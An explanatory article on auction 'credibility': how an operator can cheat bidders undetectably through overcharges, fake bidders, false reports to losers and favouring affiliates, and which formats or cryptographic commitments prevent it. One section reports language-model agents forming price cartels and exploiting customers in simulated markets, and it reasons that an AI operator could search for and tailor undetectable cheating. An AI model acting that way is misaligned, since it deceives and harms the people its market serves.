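# How to tell whether an AI-run auction, marketplace or mediation follows its own rules

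## Auctions, their operators, and cheating that no bidder can see

An auction is a way to sell something when the seller does not know what buyers would pay. Buyers submit bids, and rules announced in advance determine the winner and the price. Economists call any such set of rules a mechanism, whether participants report bids, offers or preferences, so school-admissions systems and mediated negotiations also count. The operator that runs the mechanism (in an auction, the auctioneer) can be a person, a firm or a program. It normally sees every report, while each participant sees only its own. An operator that earns more when the price is higher, and that nobody can watch, has a reason to break the announced rules, though auction theory long assumed that operators would follow them.

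### Three formats and one pair of bids

Suppose Ana and Ben want the same item, which is worth 10 to Ana and 5 to Ben. Each knows their own figure and wouldn't change it on learning the other's. Economists call these private values, and most of the theory below assumes them. The assumption fits rare art poorly, because nobody may know what a piece is truly worth. Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* explains that open bidding has an extra use in such cases, because each bid reveals something about what other people think the piece is worth.

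In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to Ana. If she bids 10 and Ben bids 5, she wins and pays 5. She has no reason to bid anything but 10. Bidding 8 would still leave the price at 5, and she would lose the item if Ben bid 9, which she would gladly have paid. Bidding 12 makes a difference only if Ben bids between 10 and 12, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. An auction format is called strategy-proof if no bidder can gain by misstating how much they value the item.

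In an ascending auction, the format familiar from salerooms, the price climbs until one bidder remains. Ben quits at 5, and Ana gets the item for 5 or a small step above it. This format is also strategy-proof, because a bidder can do no better than to stay in until the price reaches their value and then leave. Unlike in the sealed version, Ana never has to reveal that she would have gone to 10.

In a first-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays that bid. If Ana bid her full value of 10 against Ben's bid of 5, she would win but gain nothing. She will therefore bid less than 10, by an amount that depends on what she guesses about Ben. In the textbook case, there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some common maximum, and each does best to bid half their value. Ana then bids 5 and pays 5 if she wins. Average revenue in this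 case is the same in first-price and second-price sealed auctions. *Credibility in second-price auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) gives it as 33 for values between 0 and 100. An honest seller therefore has little reason to prefer either format.

Sellers often set a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, which the advertising trade calls a floor. With a reserve of 7, Ana pays 7 in the second-price auction. With a reserve of 12, nobody gets the item.

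### The price the winner cannot check

Suppose Ana bids 10 and Ben bids 5 in the second-price auction, and the operator cheats by charging Ana 9 instead of 5. Ana knows her own bid, that she won, and the price, all of which would be the same if Ben had bid 9. Ben knows that he lost and owes nothing, as he would in an honest auction, so neither bidder can detect the overcharge from what they see. The operator could get the same result by raising the reserve price to 9 after reading the bids. Buyers of online advertising have accused some of the firms that auction it of doing this.

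The first-price auction does not allow this, because Ana can compare the bill with her own bid. William Vickrey, the economist whose 1961 article introduced the second-price auction to theory, recognized this difference and described the first-price format as "automatically self-policing". *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes that description and builds its theory on the contrast between the two formats.

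Stamp dealers met this problem before economists did. *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces second-price auctions by mail back to 1893 and reports an estimate that at least several hundred stamp companies had run them before Vickrey published. It also includes an admission of cheating from Jeff Purser, who ran a stamp auction company in the 1980s. Purser had promised customers that he would reduce every winning mail bid to one step above the next highest, and at first he did. Then, when a bank loan was due, an elderly customer who trusted the firm sent in some high bids, and Purser charged him his full bid on every lot. The customer did not notice, but Purser's wife Melissa did, because she ran the business with him and could compare the invoice with the other bids. She agreed to let the charges stand if the next catalogue promised a price one step above the second-highest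 bid "unless we need the money". Purser recalculated all the invoices and decided to leave the business.

Fear of such treatment does damage even when the operator is honest. Herbert Trenchard, a collector with long experience of these sales, told Lucking-Reiley that he sends no mail bids to companies he doesn't trust and bids conservatively in mail sales generally. He also worried that a very high bid would alert the auctioneer to something valuable in the lot and lead him to withdraw it. When bidders hold back for these reasons, the second-price format loses its main attraction, which is that everyone can simply bid what the lot is worth to them.

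An operator can also invent a bidder. A shill bid is a fake bid that the seller or operator places, or has someone else place, to raise the price. Auctioneers call this taking bids "off the chandelier". According to *Identity-Compatible Auctions* (Zeng, 2025), New York City used to allow such bids only below the seller's secret reserve price and repealed that limit in 2022, though the major auction houses said they intended to keep to it. eBay forbids shill bidding and monitors for it, but an estimate that Zeng cites put shills at about 9% of the bidders in a sample of eBay's motor auctions, with shill bids in 22% of the listings.

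*Shill-Proof Auctions* (Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden, 2024) distinguishes inventing bidders from misreporting real ones, and a format that stops one may not stop the other. In a first-price auction, the operator cannot charge the winner more than she bid, but her bid depends on how much competition she thinks she faces. In the textbook case, Ana bids half her value against one rival and three quarters of it against three. If she values the item at 10 and has one real rival, an operator who announces two fake bidders raises her bid from 5 to 7.5. She cannot detect this from her bill, because it matches her bid.

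### Private messages and innocent explanations

Akbarpour and Li model the operator as someone who telephones bidders one at a time, to specify which cheating a bidder can see. The operator first announces the rules and how bidders should play under them. It then calls one bidder and gives a message that the rules provide for, such as "the price is now 6", along with the permitted replies, such as staying in or quitting. Only the operator hears the bidder's answer. The operator then calls another bidder, calls the same one again, or stops and declares an outcome. An honest operator makes the calls in the order the rules set and reports truthfully, while a dishonest one may change the order, report things that never happened, or stop with a different winner and price.

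A bidder's only evidence is the sequence of messages and replies it exchanged with the operator, whether it won, and what it paid. Akbarpour and Li call this the bidder's observation. An observation has an innocent explanation if an honest operator would have produced it for some values the other bidders might have held.

A safe deviation is a breach of the rules that leaves every bidder with an innocent explanation, whatever the bidders' true values happen to be. In symbols, let o_i(S, θ) stand for what bidder i observes when the operator follows strategy S and the bidders' true values are θ. Let H be the honest strategy. A deviation D is safe if, for every bidder i and every θ, there are imaginary values θ̂ for the other bidders such that

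o_i(D, θ) = o_i(H, (θ_i, θ̂)).

A mechanism is credible if the operator expects to do at least as well under H as under any safe deviation. A credible mechanism can therefore leave room for undetectable cheating, as long as the operator doesn't expect to gain from it.

The operator can charge Ana 9 without being caught because each bidder has an innocent explanation for what they see. Ana's is that Ben bid 9, and Ben's is the truth, that Ana bid 10. The explanations do not have to agree, and here they cannot, since Ben knows he bid 5. Because the overcharge also raises revenue, the second-price auction is not credible. The first-price auction is credible for an operator who wants revenue. Akbarpour and Li proved that a revenue-maximizing auction in which only the winner pays cannot be both credible and strategy-proof if it is settled in a single round of sealed bids.

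The definition also applies outside auctions. Akbarpour and Li's simplest example is a middleman between one seller and one buyer. The seller names a price, the middleman passes it on, the buyer accepts or refuses, and the middleman earns a 10% commission on a sale. If the seller names 100 and the buyer accepts, an honest middleman earns 10. If the middleman quotes 120 instead and the buyer accepts, the seller still receives 90 and the middleman keeps 30. Neither party can detect the markup, because the seller sees a sale at 100 and the buyer is told that the seller asked for 120. Unlike the overcharge in the second-price auction, this deviation risks losing the sale, because a buyer who would have paid 100 may refuse 120. With these numbers, quoting 120 earns the middleman more on average as long as it drives away fewer than two thirds of the buyers who would have accepted 100.

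That calculation depends on what the middleman believes about buyers, which an outsider may not know. Akbarpour and Li therefore offer a second version of the definition, which *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) also adopts. Under this version, a deviation counts against the mechanism only if it never brings in less than honest play and sometimes brings in more. The second-price auction still fails because of the overcharge, but a markup that sometimes loses the sale doesn't count against the brokerage. This standard is easier to apply and to pass, and an operator that forecasts its buyers well could exploit it by using deviations that sometimes bring in less but are profitable on average.

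### What the definition takes for granted

The bidders in this model do not tell each other what they saw. If Ana and Ben talked after the sale, the 9 and the 5 would reveal that the operator had cheated. Akbarpour and Li show that when some bidders pool what they saw, fewer deviations are safe, because the operator needs one explanation that fits the whole group. But in the second-price auction, pooling prevents safe cheating only if every bidder takes part. If one stays out, the operator can attribute the false bid to that bidder. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) contains a similar result for stable methods of assigning pupils to schools, under which no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they got. For any such method, there are cases where a deviation is safe even when every pupil but one sees the entire assignment.

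It is also unrealistic to tell participants to talk more, even though their silence protects a cheating operator. Mobile carriers bidding for radio spectrum do not want rivals to learn what a band is worth to them, and many procurement auctions forbid bidders from conferring because bidders who confer can also collude.

Bidders must also know what the operator promised. Whether an operator's conduct is innocent depends on the rules it announced, and loose rules permit almost anything. Komo and colleagues cite the conditions of sale at Christie's in New York, which let the auctioneer push the bidding up or down at will. Under the clause Melissa Purser proposed, her husband's invoices would likewise have broken no rule. Most of the harm comes from operators departing from what they promised. An operator who intends to charge winners their full bids can avoid this by announcing a first-price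 auction, so that bidders know to shade their bids.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Credibility is defined relative to what the operator wants, and the main results assume that it wants revenue and puts no value on keeping the item. Suppose that in the first-price auction, with Ana bidding 10 and Ben bidding 5, the operator secretly owns a share in Ben's company. It tells Ana that someone outbid her and sells to Ben for 5. The deviation is safe because each bidder has an innocent explanation for the result. Ana could have lost to a bid of 11, and Ben could have won because nobody else bid above 5. An operator interested only in revenue would never do this, since it loses 5, but this one may gain more than that through its share in Ben's company. Vickrey's self-policing format therefore protects the price the winner pays but not the choice of winner.

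### When the operator is a program

Human sellers in Dianat and Freer's laboratory experiment cheated, but less than they could have. Forty-eight people played sellers for ten rounds each. They saw two sealed bids and could charge the winner anything up to the winner's own bid, although the stated rule was to charge the second-highest bid. Forty-five of them overcharged at least once, but only six took the maximum every time, and on average sellers took about 60% of the gap between the two bids. In the same game without a stated rule, sellers took 27 percentage points more of the gap, so stating the rule restrained them somewhat even without enforcement. Bidders seem to have anticipated this partial overcharging. They bid about 83% of their value, compared with 74% in a first-price auction and 101% in a second-price auction whose seller could not interfere.

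A program has this reluctance only if its makers put it there, and the little evidence at hand on AI agents in markets is not reassuring. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated marketplaces, cites an earlier competition, Vending-Bench Arena, in which leading models turned to monopolistic exploitation and de facto price cartels on their own. The study's own agents also made the opposite mistake, undercutting one another below cost. These agents were traders, not operators, so they are limited evidence of how an AI operator would behave. Still, an agent that pursues profit by whatever means the market permits would have many opportunities to do so as the operator.

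Such an operator can look for deviations that nobody has thought to forbid. Akbarpour and Li describe a three-person mechanism in which the operator can gain undetected only by questioning the participants in the wrong order. If it followed the proper order and then changed the result at the end, one of the three would know that the result was impossible. A rule against false invoices would not prohibit this. The search can also be automated, since part of their proof is an algorithm that constructs a profitable safe deviation for a whole class of auction formats. A program could also search without the proof, by trying variants against simulated bidders.

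A program can also vary how much it overcharges each customer. Purser overcharged the customer who trusted him, and a program with every customer's bidding history could do this systematically, taking the whole gap from those who never query a bill and a tenth of it from those who do.

When auctions repeat, small gains from cheating become worthwhile, and the operator can cheat even in first-price auctions. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies an operator who awards every item correctly and charges the correct price but lies to losers about the bid that beat them. The operator tells each loser the higher of the real winning bid and a random fake bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ana each time and her rivals' best bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A bid of p wins with probability p/10, so her expected profit is (10 − p)(p/10), which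 is highest when she bids 5. If the fake bids follow the same distribution and she believes the reports, she thinks a bid of p wins with probability only (p/10)². Her expected profit then seems to be (10 − p)(p/10)², so she bids about 6.67. The operator gains from her higher bids in later auctions, even though each auction awards the item and charges for it correctly.

Ana can defend herself by ignoring the reports and learning only from whether she won, but she then learns more slowly. Over T auctions, her total loss compared with ideal bidding grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, whereas with honest reports it could have grown as the square root of T. Over a million auctions, leaving constants aside, she would lose 10,000 instead of 1,000.

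Repetition also helps the bidders. A deviation counts as safe if an innocent explanation exists, however unlikely. A winner who pays 99% of her bid once probably faced a rival who bid almost as much. If she pays 99% a thousand times in a row, each price still has an innocent explanation, but she has good reason not to believe these explanations. A careful operator would respond by making its overcharges look like ordinary variation, which limits how much it can take.

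The hardest change to deal with is that the program's objective may be unknown, possibly even to the firm that deployed it. A human auctioneer on commission wants a higher price, and bidders can reason from that. A trained system may have learned to favour long-term customers, sellers who bring in volume, or some measure that correlated with revenue during training. Without knowing the objective, one cannot say which safe deviations would advance it, or whether any mechanism is credible when the system runs it.

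### Where a safeguard can act

One approach is to choose rules under which the operator gains nothing by cheating in ways no bidder can detect. This requires no inspector, but the operator's objective must be known.

Technical binding leaves an operator fewer ways to break the rules undetected. Cryptography can let the operator prove that the price follows from the bids without publishing them. Akbarpour and Li write that this typically requires a public bulletin board, a sound way of sharing keys, and a service that releases decryption keys only at set times. Bidders also have to be persuaded that the system works. A proof that 9 was the second-highest bid would still not show that a real buyer made it.

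Participants, like the operator, can take advantage of repeated auctions. They can run tests by submitting experimental bids, keeping records and pooling them. Akbarpour and Li think this is plausible for online advertising, where auctions are frequent, but much less so for spectrum licences or the sale of a state-owned company, which may happen only once.

Outside oversight gives the whole record to someone who, like Melissa Purser, is not a bidder, and who can penalize the operator for any cheating it reveals. Vickrey suggested handing the auction to a third party with no stake in the result. Akbarpour and Li doubt that such parties are easy to find, because running a sale takes effort and the usual way to motivate effort is a share of the price. eBay, for instance, charged 10% in most categories in 2020, up to a cap of $750. A program doesn't need a commission as motivation, so it could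 be the disinterested third party Vickrey wanted, provided that nobody trained it to raise revenue. Bidders would again have to take that on trust or find a way to check it.

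## Choosing a format in which the operator gains nothing by cheating

A revenue-maximizing auction of a single item cannot take one round of sealed bids, be strategy-proof and be credible all at once, a result Akbarpour and Li call a trilemma. It can have any two of these properties, and only one familiar format has each pair.

| Format, with the best reserve price | One round of sealed bids | Strategy-proof | Credible |
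|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

The proof assumes that bidders' private values are independent, so one bidder's value carries no information about another's, and symmetric, so the operator expects the same range of values from every bidder. It also requires that only the winner pays and that the auction is optimal. An auction is optimal if no other auction brings in more money on average, given that bidders act in their own interest and can stay away without paying.

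The last condition concerns the distribution of values. Suppose F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is below v, and f(v) is the density at v. The bidder's virtual value is

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

The virtual value is roughly what the seller gains by selling to a bidder with value v, after allowing for the lower prices that bidders with higher values would then pay. The distribution is regular if the virtual value rises with v, and the best reserve price is the v at which the virtual value reaches zero. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the virtual value is 2v − 10, so the best reserve is 5, even for a seller who has no use for the item.

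The credible formats do not need a public saleroom, and the ascending auction in the table can run entirely over private telephone calls. The Dutch auction, in which the price falls until a bidder claims the item, is also credible, but it is neither sealed-bid nor strategy-proof.

### Why the winner of a sealed-bid auction must pay its own bid

In any sealed-bid auction where Ana's price depends on what others bid, the operator can charge her more whenever some other set of rival bids would have justified the higher price, just as it could charge her 9 instead of 5 in the second-price auction. Because the operator gains by doing so, the auction is not credible.

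In a credible sealed-bid auction, the winner's payment must therefore depend only on the winner's own message, so that payment can be called the bid. When values are symmetric and regular, an optimal auction sells to the bidder with the highest value, provided it clears the reserve. Bidders with higher values bid more, so the highest bid wins and the auction is first-price. Such an auction can't be strategy-proof, because a bidder who pays her own bid has a reason to bid less than her value.

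In a first-price auction, the operator cannot increase its revenue by cheating in a way that bidders can't recognize. Any such sale brings in exactly one of the bids, and following the rules already brings in the highest one.

Some auctions also charge the losers, for example through an entry fee. Akbarpour and Li show that if no bidder can be certain of winning, the credible sealed-bid formats are those they call twin-bid auctions. Each bidder picks a pair of amounts from a menu: W, which it pays if it wins, and L, which it pays if it loses. The item goes to the bidder with the largest W − L. Suppose Ana picks 8 and 1 while Ben picks 9 and 3. Ana wins, because her difference is 7 and Ben's is 6. Selling to her also brings in more money, 8 + 3 = 11 compared with 9 + 1 = 10 from selling to Ben. An operator who had promised the item to the bidder with the highest W would have to sell to Ben,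 and would earn more by breaking that promise.

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their bid whether they win or not, so W equals L and the operator doesn't care who wins. But the operator stays honest only if the item costs nothing to hand over. If delivery costs 1, the operator does better to collect the money, keep the item and tell each bidder that somebody else won.

### Why fake bids lose money in an ascending auction

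Suppose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the reserve is 5, and Ben has just quit at 6. An honest operator sells to Ana at 6. A dishonest one could pretend that Ben is still in and ask her for 7. It knows only that her value lies between 6 and 10, so the chance that she accepts is 3/4, and the operator would earn 5.25 on average instead of a certain 6. A higher price p would earn p(10 − p)/4 on average, which falls as p rises above 5.

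If the reserve were 2, the operator could profit from fake bids. If Ben quit at 2, an operator who asked Ana for 5 would make the sale with probability 5/8 and earn 3.125 on average, more than the 2 it would earn by following the rules. The ascending auction is credible because its reserve is already as high as the operator wants.

The general proof relies on the fact that Ana can do no better than stay in until the price reaches her value, whatever undetectable scheme the operator follows. Bidders therefore behave just as they would if the operator had announced the scheme as its rule. If the scheme raised revenue, the announced version would earn more than an auction that is already optimal, which is impossible.

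The proof also requires that the operator know no more about Ana than about anyone else. A program may be able to infer from her bidding history, with fair confidence, that her value is close to 10, and fake bids up to 9 then carry little risk. Akbarpour and Li consider the case where everyone knows that bidders differ. The operator would then gain by secretly setting a separate reserve price for each bidder. The credible alternative is to announce the unequal treatment in advance, so that one bidder may have to offer $100 to beat another's $50. Akbarpour and Li also note that strong bidders sometimes hide behind proxies to avoid such pricing. Bidders have the same reason to hide their identity from a program that stores their past bids.

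### An operator that cares who wins

So far the operator has wanted only revenue. But the operator with a hidden interest in Ben's company might earn an extra 4 elsewhere whenever that company wins. If Ana bids 10 and Ben's company bids 7 in a first-price auction, selling to Ana brings the operator 10, while selling to Ben's company brings 7 + 4 = 11. The operator therefore sells to Ben's company, and Ana sees only that she lost.

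To win, Ana would have had to outbid Ben by more than 4, and nobody told her. This hidden handicap grows if the operator sells on somebody else's behalf. With a 10% commission, the operator loses only 0.30 by choosing the lower bid, so any side benefit above 0.30 makes that choice profitable.

The operator can also gain by cheating in an ascending auction. Suppose Ana would go to 10 and Ben to 7. If the operator is honest, the auction ends when Ben quits, and Ana pays about 7. But the operator can stop calling Ben once he has accepted 7 and keep raising Ana's price as though a rival were still bidding. She quits at 10, Ben gets the item for 7, and the operator earns 11 instead of 7. Cheating gains it 4, compared with 1 in the first-price auction, because Ana would have paid no more than Ben did. Fake bids are normally unprofitable because they risk losing the sale, but here Ben will still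 buy at 7. The operator needs to know Ben's limit to stop in time, but an affiliate can tell it. Without that knowledge, it can still make Ben more likely to win by keeping Ana's price a few steps ahead of his.

Publishing the bids would let Ana see 7 beat 10 and object, but it doesn't prevent cheating if the operator owns Ben's company outright and keeps the sale price. Ben's company can then bid 10.50, which costs the group nothing because the money only moves between its own accounts. The published record shows that the highest bidder won and paid its bid. The group gives up Ana's 10 but gets an item worth at least 7 to Ben's company, plus the 4 it earns elsewhere, for a total of at least 11.

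If Ben's company had bid without looking at Ana's bid, nobody would have broken a rule, because the group would be keeping something it values more than she does. Reading her bid first would break the rules, and the record doesn't show whether that happened. Publication works better when the price goes to an outside seller, because the group must then actually pay more than Ana offered, and the seller can confirm that the money arrived.

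This example is reasoned from Akbarpour and Li's definitions and is not one of their theorems. A footnote in their paper extends their results for revenue, with small modifications, to an operator that wants to maximise a weighted average of revenue and social welfare, which here means the item's value to whoever gets it. That extension doesn't cover the affiliate case, because revenue and welfare favour bidders only for valuing the item highly, while the extra 4 depends on who wins. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026), a study of markets for services that draw on shared capacity, lists favouring affiliates over higher-paying outsiders among the ways an operator can cheat.

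One honest option is for the operator to announce its preference. If the rules say that bids from Ben's company count for 4 more than their face value, and the winner still pays its own bid, then the operator earns most by following them. The proof is the same as for the ordinary first-price auction, with bid plus side benefit in place of the bid. However, outsiders may stay away from such a sale, and nobody can check that the operator's side benefit is really 4. If it were 6, the operator would still cheat whenever Ana bid between 4 and 6 more than Ben.

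### A seller whose costs nobody else knows

The trilemma also assumes that bidders can work out the seller's best reserve. But sellers often have a private minimum price, as when someone sells a house. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the optimal first-price auction is not credible when the seller has such private information.

In their example, Ana and Ben each value the item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.7. The best reserve is 1 for the low-cost seller and 2 for the high-cost one. A bidder who values the item at 2 bids 5/3, about 1.67, when the reserve is 1, and 2 when the reserve is 2. Suppose the low-cost seller tells Ana the reserve is 1 and she bids 1.67. If the seller follows the rules, it earns 1.67 whatever Ben does. But if it tells Ben the reserve is 2, he bids 2 half the time, and otherwise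 the seller accepts Ana's 1.67, for an average of 1.83. Neither bidder can object, because an honest seller could have set either reserve.

If the early bids are disappointing, the seller can instead cheat by lowering the reserve for the last bidder, who doesn't know he is last and so bids as though he faced a full set of rivals. Banchio and colleagues prove that, with continuous ranges of values and costs, one trick or the other is profitable with probability 1. They also prove that no other sealed-bid format can be both optimal and credible for such a seller. The seller doesn't benefit in the end, since bidders who expect this cheating bid less.

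The seller gains nothing by cheating in the ascending auction because it can return to Ana. Once she has accepted a price, the seller's most profitable next step is to ask Ben to beat it and let the two compete, which the rules already require. The Dutch auction may reward cheating. In one example, the seller's cost is 0.7 and every bidder but the last has declined at a reserve of 2. The seller earns at least 0.70 on average, instead of 0.65, by quietly lowering the reserve to 1 for the last bidder.

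The seller can fix the sealed-bid format by publicly announcing the reserve before taking any bids. Even a public deadline is enough, such as a rule that all offers for a house arrive at noon on Sunday, because the seller then can't learn anything from one bidder in time to use it on another.

These repairs don't prevent side deals. In the same example, the low-cost seller could approach Ana before the announcement and offer to set a public reserve of 2, then sell to her privately at 1.48 if Ben doesn't meet it. If Ana values the item at 2, her expected profit rises from at most 0.25 to 0.26 and the seller's revenue rises from 1.67 to 1.74, both at Ben's expense. Banchio and colleagues show that the optimal ascending auction prevents such deals if the seller approaches one bidder before the bidding and cares only about profit.

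A seller who makes no such announcements can still run a credible sealed-bid auction by allowing the same bid amounts whatever her cost is and keeping the right to refuse every bid. In one of the paper's examples, two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and the seller's cost is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. If the rules allow a bid of exactly 0.5 or any bid of 0.625 or more, the seller earns 0.263 on average. The standard formula gives about 0.266 for a seller whom bidders trust completely, so using the credible format lowers her average earnings by about 1% in this case.

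### Invented rivals and second offers

In the earlier example, telling Ana about two bidders who didn't exist raised her first-price bid from 5 to 7.5. The trilemma doesn't cover this trick, because it assumes that everyone knows the number of bidders. Zeng lets the number of buyers vary at random and lets anyone create fake bidders for free. He compares "lit" auctions, which reveal the number of bidders, with "dark" ones, which conceal it.

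A lit auction reveals the number of bidders, and a dark auction hides it. No revenue-maximizing lit auction can deter the seller from placing fake bids if it also ensures that bidders never pay more than the item is worth to them. Among revenue-maximizing dark auctions with the same protection, the first-price auction is essentially the only one in which neither the seller nor the buyers gain from fake identities. A bidder in that auction bases her bid on how many rivals such sales usually attract, and no announcement changes it. An honest seller loses no revenue by hiding the number of bidders, since lit and dark auctions bring in the same amount on average when nobody cheats. If the number has to be public, then under slightly stronger requirements the best a seller can do is post a fixed price, which gives up the extra revenue that competition would bring.

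Zeng's test is stricter than Akbarpour and Li's in one respect: the seller must have nothing to gain from fake bids even if it knows exactly what the item is worth to each buyer. An ascending auction fails this test because an operator who knows that Ana will pay up to 10 can bid her up to just below 10. The dark first-price auction passes because she pays what she bid. The case for first-price over ascending is therefore stronger when the operator is a program that can predict accurately what its customers will pay.

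First-price auctions have their own weakness, because a bid can reveal what the item is worth to the bidder. In the textbook case with one rival, Ana bids half her value, so the operator can infer from a bid of 5 that the item is worth 10 to her. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) considers an operator that ignores the bid and later makes her a take-it-or-leave-it offer near 10. She would accept it, whatever she had said about her limit. The offer might come much later or from another company, so she may not connect it with her bid. A bidder who foresees this will not bid half her value, so the usual first-price equilibrium no longer holds.

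The model fits platforms that learn what people would pay from surveys and conversations and never commit to a rule for using the answers. So far it is more useful as a warning than as a design. Sornwanee proves only that, for a single buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the price must be 1/2 regardless of what the buyer has said. An ascending auction should be less vulnerable to second offers, though the paper doesn't cover it. When Ana wins at 6, the operator has learned only that her value is above 6, and by the same arithmetic as for fake bids, a higher final offer loses money on average.

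### Several items and shared capacity

The ascending auction extends to some sales with more than one winner. In their *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"* (2020), Akbarpour and Li prove that a credible, strategy-proof and optimal auction exists when the possible sets of winners form a matroid. This means that if one feasible set is smaller than another, some member of the larger set can be added to the smaller one and the result is still feasible. Selling at most k identical licences to bidders who want one each meets this condition, and so does a cap on the number that go to incumbents. The auction raises the price for the weakest remaining bidder. A bidder wins at its current price as soon as no combination of the others could exclude it.

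Akbarpour and Li also relax the assumption that bidders' values are independent. If a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely, an auction can in theory collect everything the bidders would be willing to pay, by making each one's payment depend on the others' reports. The operator can misstate those reports, so the standard versions of such auctions are not credible, and in one of their examples no credible version exists. A modified ascending auction, whose final reserve depends on where the losers quit, remains credible and earns the most among auctions in which no bidder ever regrets bidding honestly or taking part.

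Auctions are much harder to design when bidders want several different items, because the optimal auction can be extremely complicated even when a bundle is worth just the sum of its parts. Sellers can do reasonably well by charging an entry fee and then auctioning the items separately, but the operator can cheat if it sets the fee after seeing the bids. *Multi-item Non-truthful Auctions Achieve Good Revenue* (Daskalakis, Fishelson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an operator sees from the bids that a bidder stands to gain $1,400 and sets that bidder's fee at $1,399. The bidder may be suspicious but cannot prove that the operator cheated.

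Daskalakis and colleagues fix each bidder's fee in advance, using only what the operator knew before the bids. The operator then sells each item in a separate all-pay auction, where bidders pay their bids even if they lose. If a bidder declines to pay the fee, the operator simulates that bidder and discards whatever the simulated bidder wins, so that the others face the competition they expected. With a small modification, this sealed-bid format is credible. Either it or a separate optimal auction for each item, whichever earns more, brings in at least a constant fraction of the best possible revenue. The guaranteed fractions in this line of work are low, such as 1/28 for a related version with second-price auctions, or 1/14 with a tighter argument. Actual revenue may be much higher, but few sellers could persuade bidders to accept all-pay auctions.

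Lovén and colleagues prove a similar trilemma for shared capacity, such as slices of a mobile network or time on a nearby server, which software agents might buy on a user's behalf. No sealed-bid mechanism is at once optimal, strategy-proof and credible when each buyer's only private information is its value per unit and the buyers have a realistic chance of competing for the same capacity.

In the paper's smallest example, a server can supply up to 2 units to each of two buyers, but only 3 in total. Ana bids 10 per unit and Ben bids 5, so Ana gets 2 units and Ben gets 1. A strategy-proof rule charges Ana 5, the value to Ben of the one unit he loses because she takes part. The operator pretends that Ben bid 6 and charges Ana 6.

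In simulated markets with tight capacity, Lovén and colleagues found that the operator gained far more by inventing a rival bidder (0.9% to 2.2% of the total value the market created) than by misstating a real rival's bid (0.003% to 0.02%). Checking that bidders exist therefore matters more in these markets than checking what they bid. A firm that supplies the capacity can also drive up the price by understating how much it has before bidding begins, and an inspection of the auction alone would miss this.

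### Matching the format to the sale

Speed often decides the format. An advertising auction that must finish in milliseconds has no time for several rounds, so first-price is the credible option, and ad exchanges eventually moved to it. Sealed bidding can also attract more small bidders and shift sales towards them, as Athey, Levin and Seira found in a study of US Forest Service timber sales cited by Akbarpour and Li. An operator who chooses a sealed first-price auction should announce the reserve publicly, set one deadline for everybody and keep the number of bidders secret. A second-price auction makes sense only if something besides the rules themselves forces the operator to follow them, such as the cryptographic commitments that get around the trilemma.

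Inexperienced bidders are better off in an ascending auction, where they need to know only their own limit. In a first-price auction they have to guess how others will bid, which favours bidders with data and rewards spying on rivals. Software can make the rounds of an ascending auction quick enough for many sales, but it must belong to the bidder. If Ana gives her limit of 10 to a bidding assistant that the operator runs, she has in effect entered a second-price auction, because the operator knows her limit from the start and can push the price up to it.

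Choosing a format helps least when the operator cares who wins. If the operator's preference is known and fixed, it can be written into the rules as a bid credit. If the preference is unknown or changes, as may happen when the operator is a trained program, nobody can say how large the credit should be. Someone then has to remove the operator's interest in who wins, either by splitting up the operator or by routing payments around it. Lovén and colleagues prove that routing payments around the operator can restore credibility, but only if the operator has no affiliates among the bidders and not even a small ownership stake in those who receive the money.

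## Binding the operator with cryptography and public records

The operator of a second-price auction can overcharge the winner because it reads the bids before it sets the price. Cryptography can make the operator commit to every bid, including any it invents, before it learns Ana's bid. This avoids the trilemma for sealed bids, but it requires a second round of messages and assumes that the operator can't break the cryptography.

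### Sealing a number

The basic tool is a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. A bidder, Ana, puts her bid and a random number into a public formula and sends the result. She later reveals the bid and the random number, and anyone can rerun the formula to check them. The scheme is hiding if the receiver can't learn anything about the bid from the result. It is binding if Ana can't find a different bid that gives the same result.

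Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, describe a standard example, the Pedersen scheme. The envelope for a bid m with random number r is

c = g^m × h^r,

where g and h are public numbers and only the remainder after division by a large prime counts. A toy version has g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23. If Ana bids 10 and draws r = 4, then 2^10 leaves a remainder of 12, 3^4 also leaves 12, and their product leaves 6, so she sends 6. A bid of 5 with r = 6 would give 6 as well. Some random number leads from every possible bid to 6, so the operator learns nothing from it.

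The toy version hides the bid but doesn't bind Ana, because she could find the second pair by trial and error and claim to have bid 5. With a prime hundreds of digits long, finding a second pair would mean solving a problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, and whose difficulty protects much internet traffic. The receiver picks h so that the sender has no shortcut to a second pair.

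Auctions also need a third property, non-malleability, which means that nobody can turn one bidder's envelope into a valid envelope for a related bid. Without it, the operator can cheat Ana even though it can't read the bid in her envelope, 6. It halves the 6 to get 3, which is a valid envelope for a bid of 9 with the same random number. When Ana opens her envelope by revealing her bid of 10 and her random number, 4, the operator opens its own with 9 and 4, and she pays 9. Ferreira and Weinberg note that adding suitable digital signatures to the Pedersen scheme makes it non-malleable.

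### A bid that the operator may leave sealed

Ferreira and Weinberg start with a simple two-round auction. In the first round, each bidder sends the operator a sealed bid, and the operator forwards all the sealed bids to all the bidders. In the second round, the bidders open their bids and the operator forwards the contents. The sale then follows second-price rules with a reserve. Everyone can work out the price for themselves, and bidding one's true value is still best if the others follow the rules.

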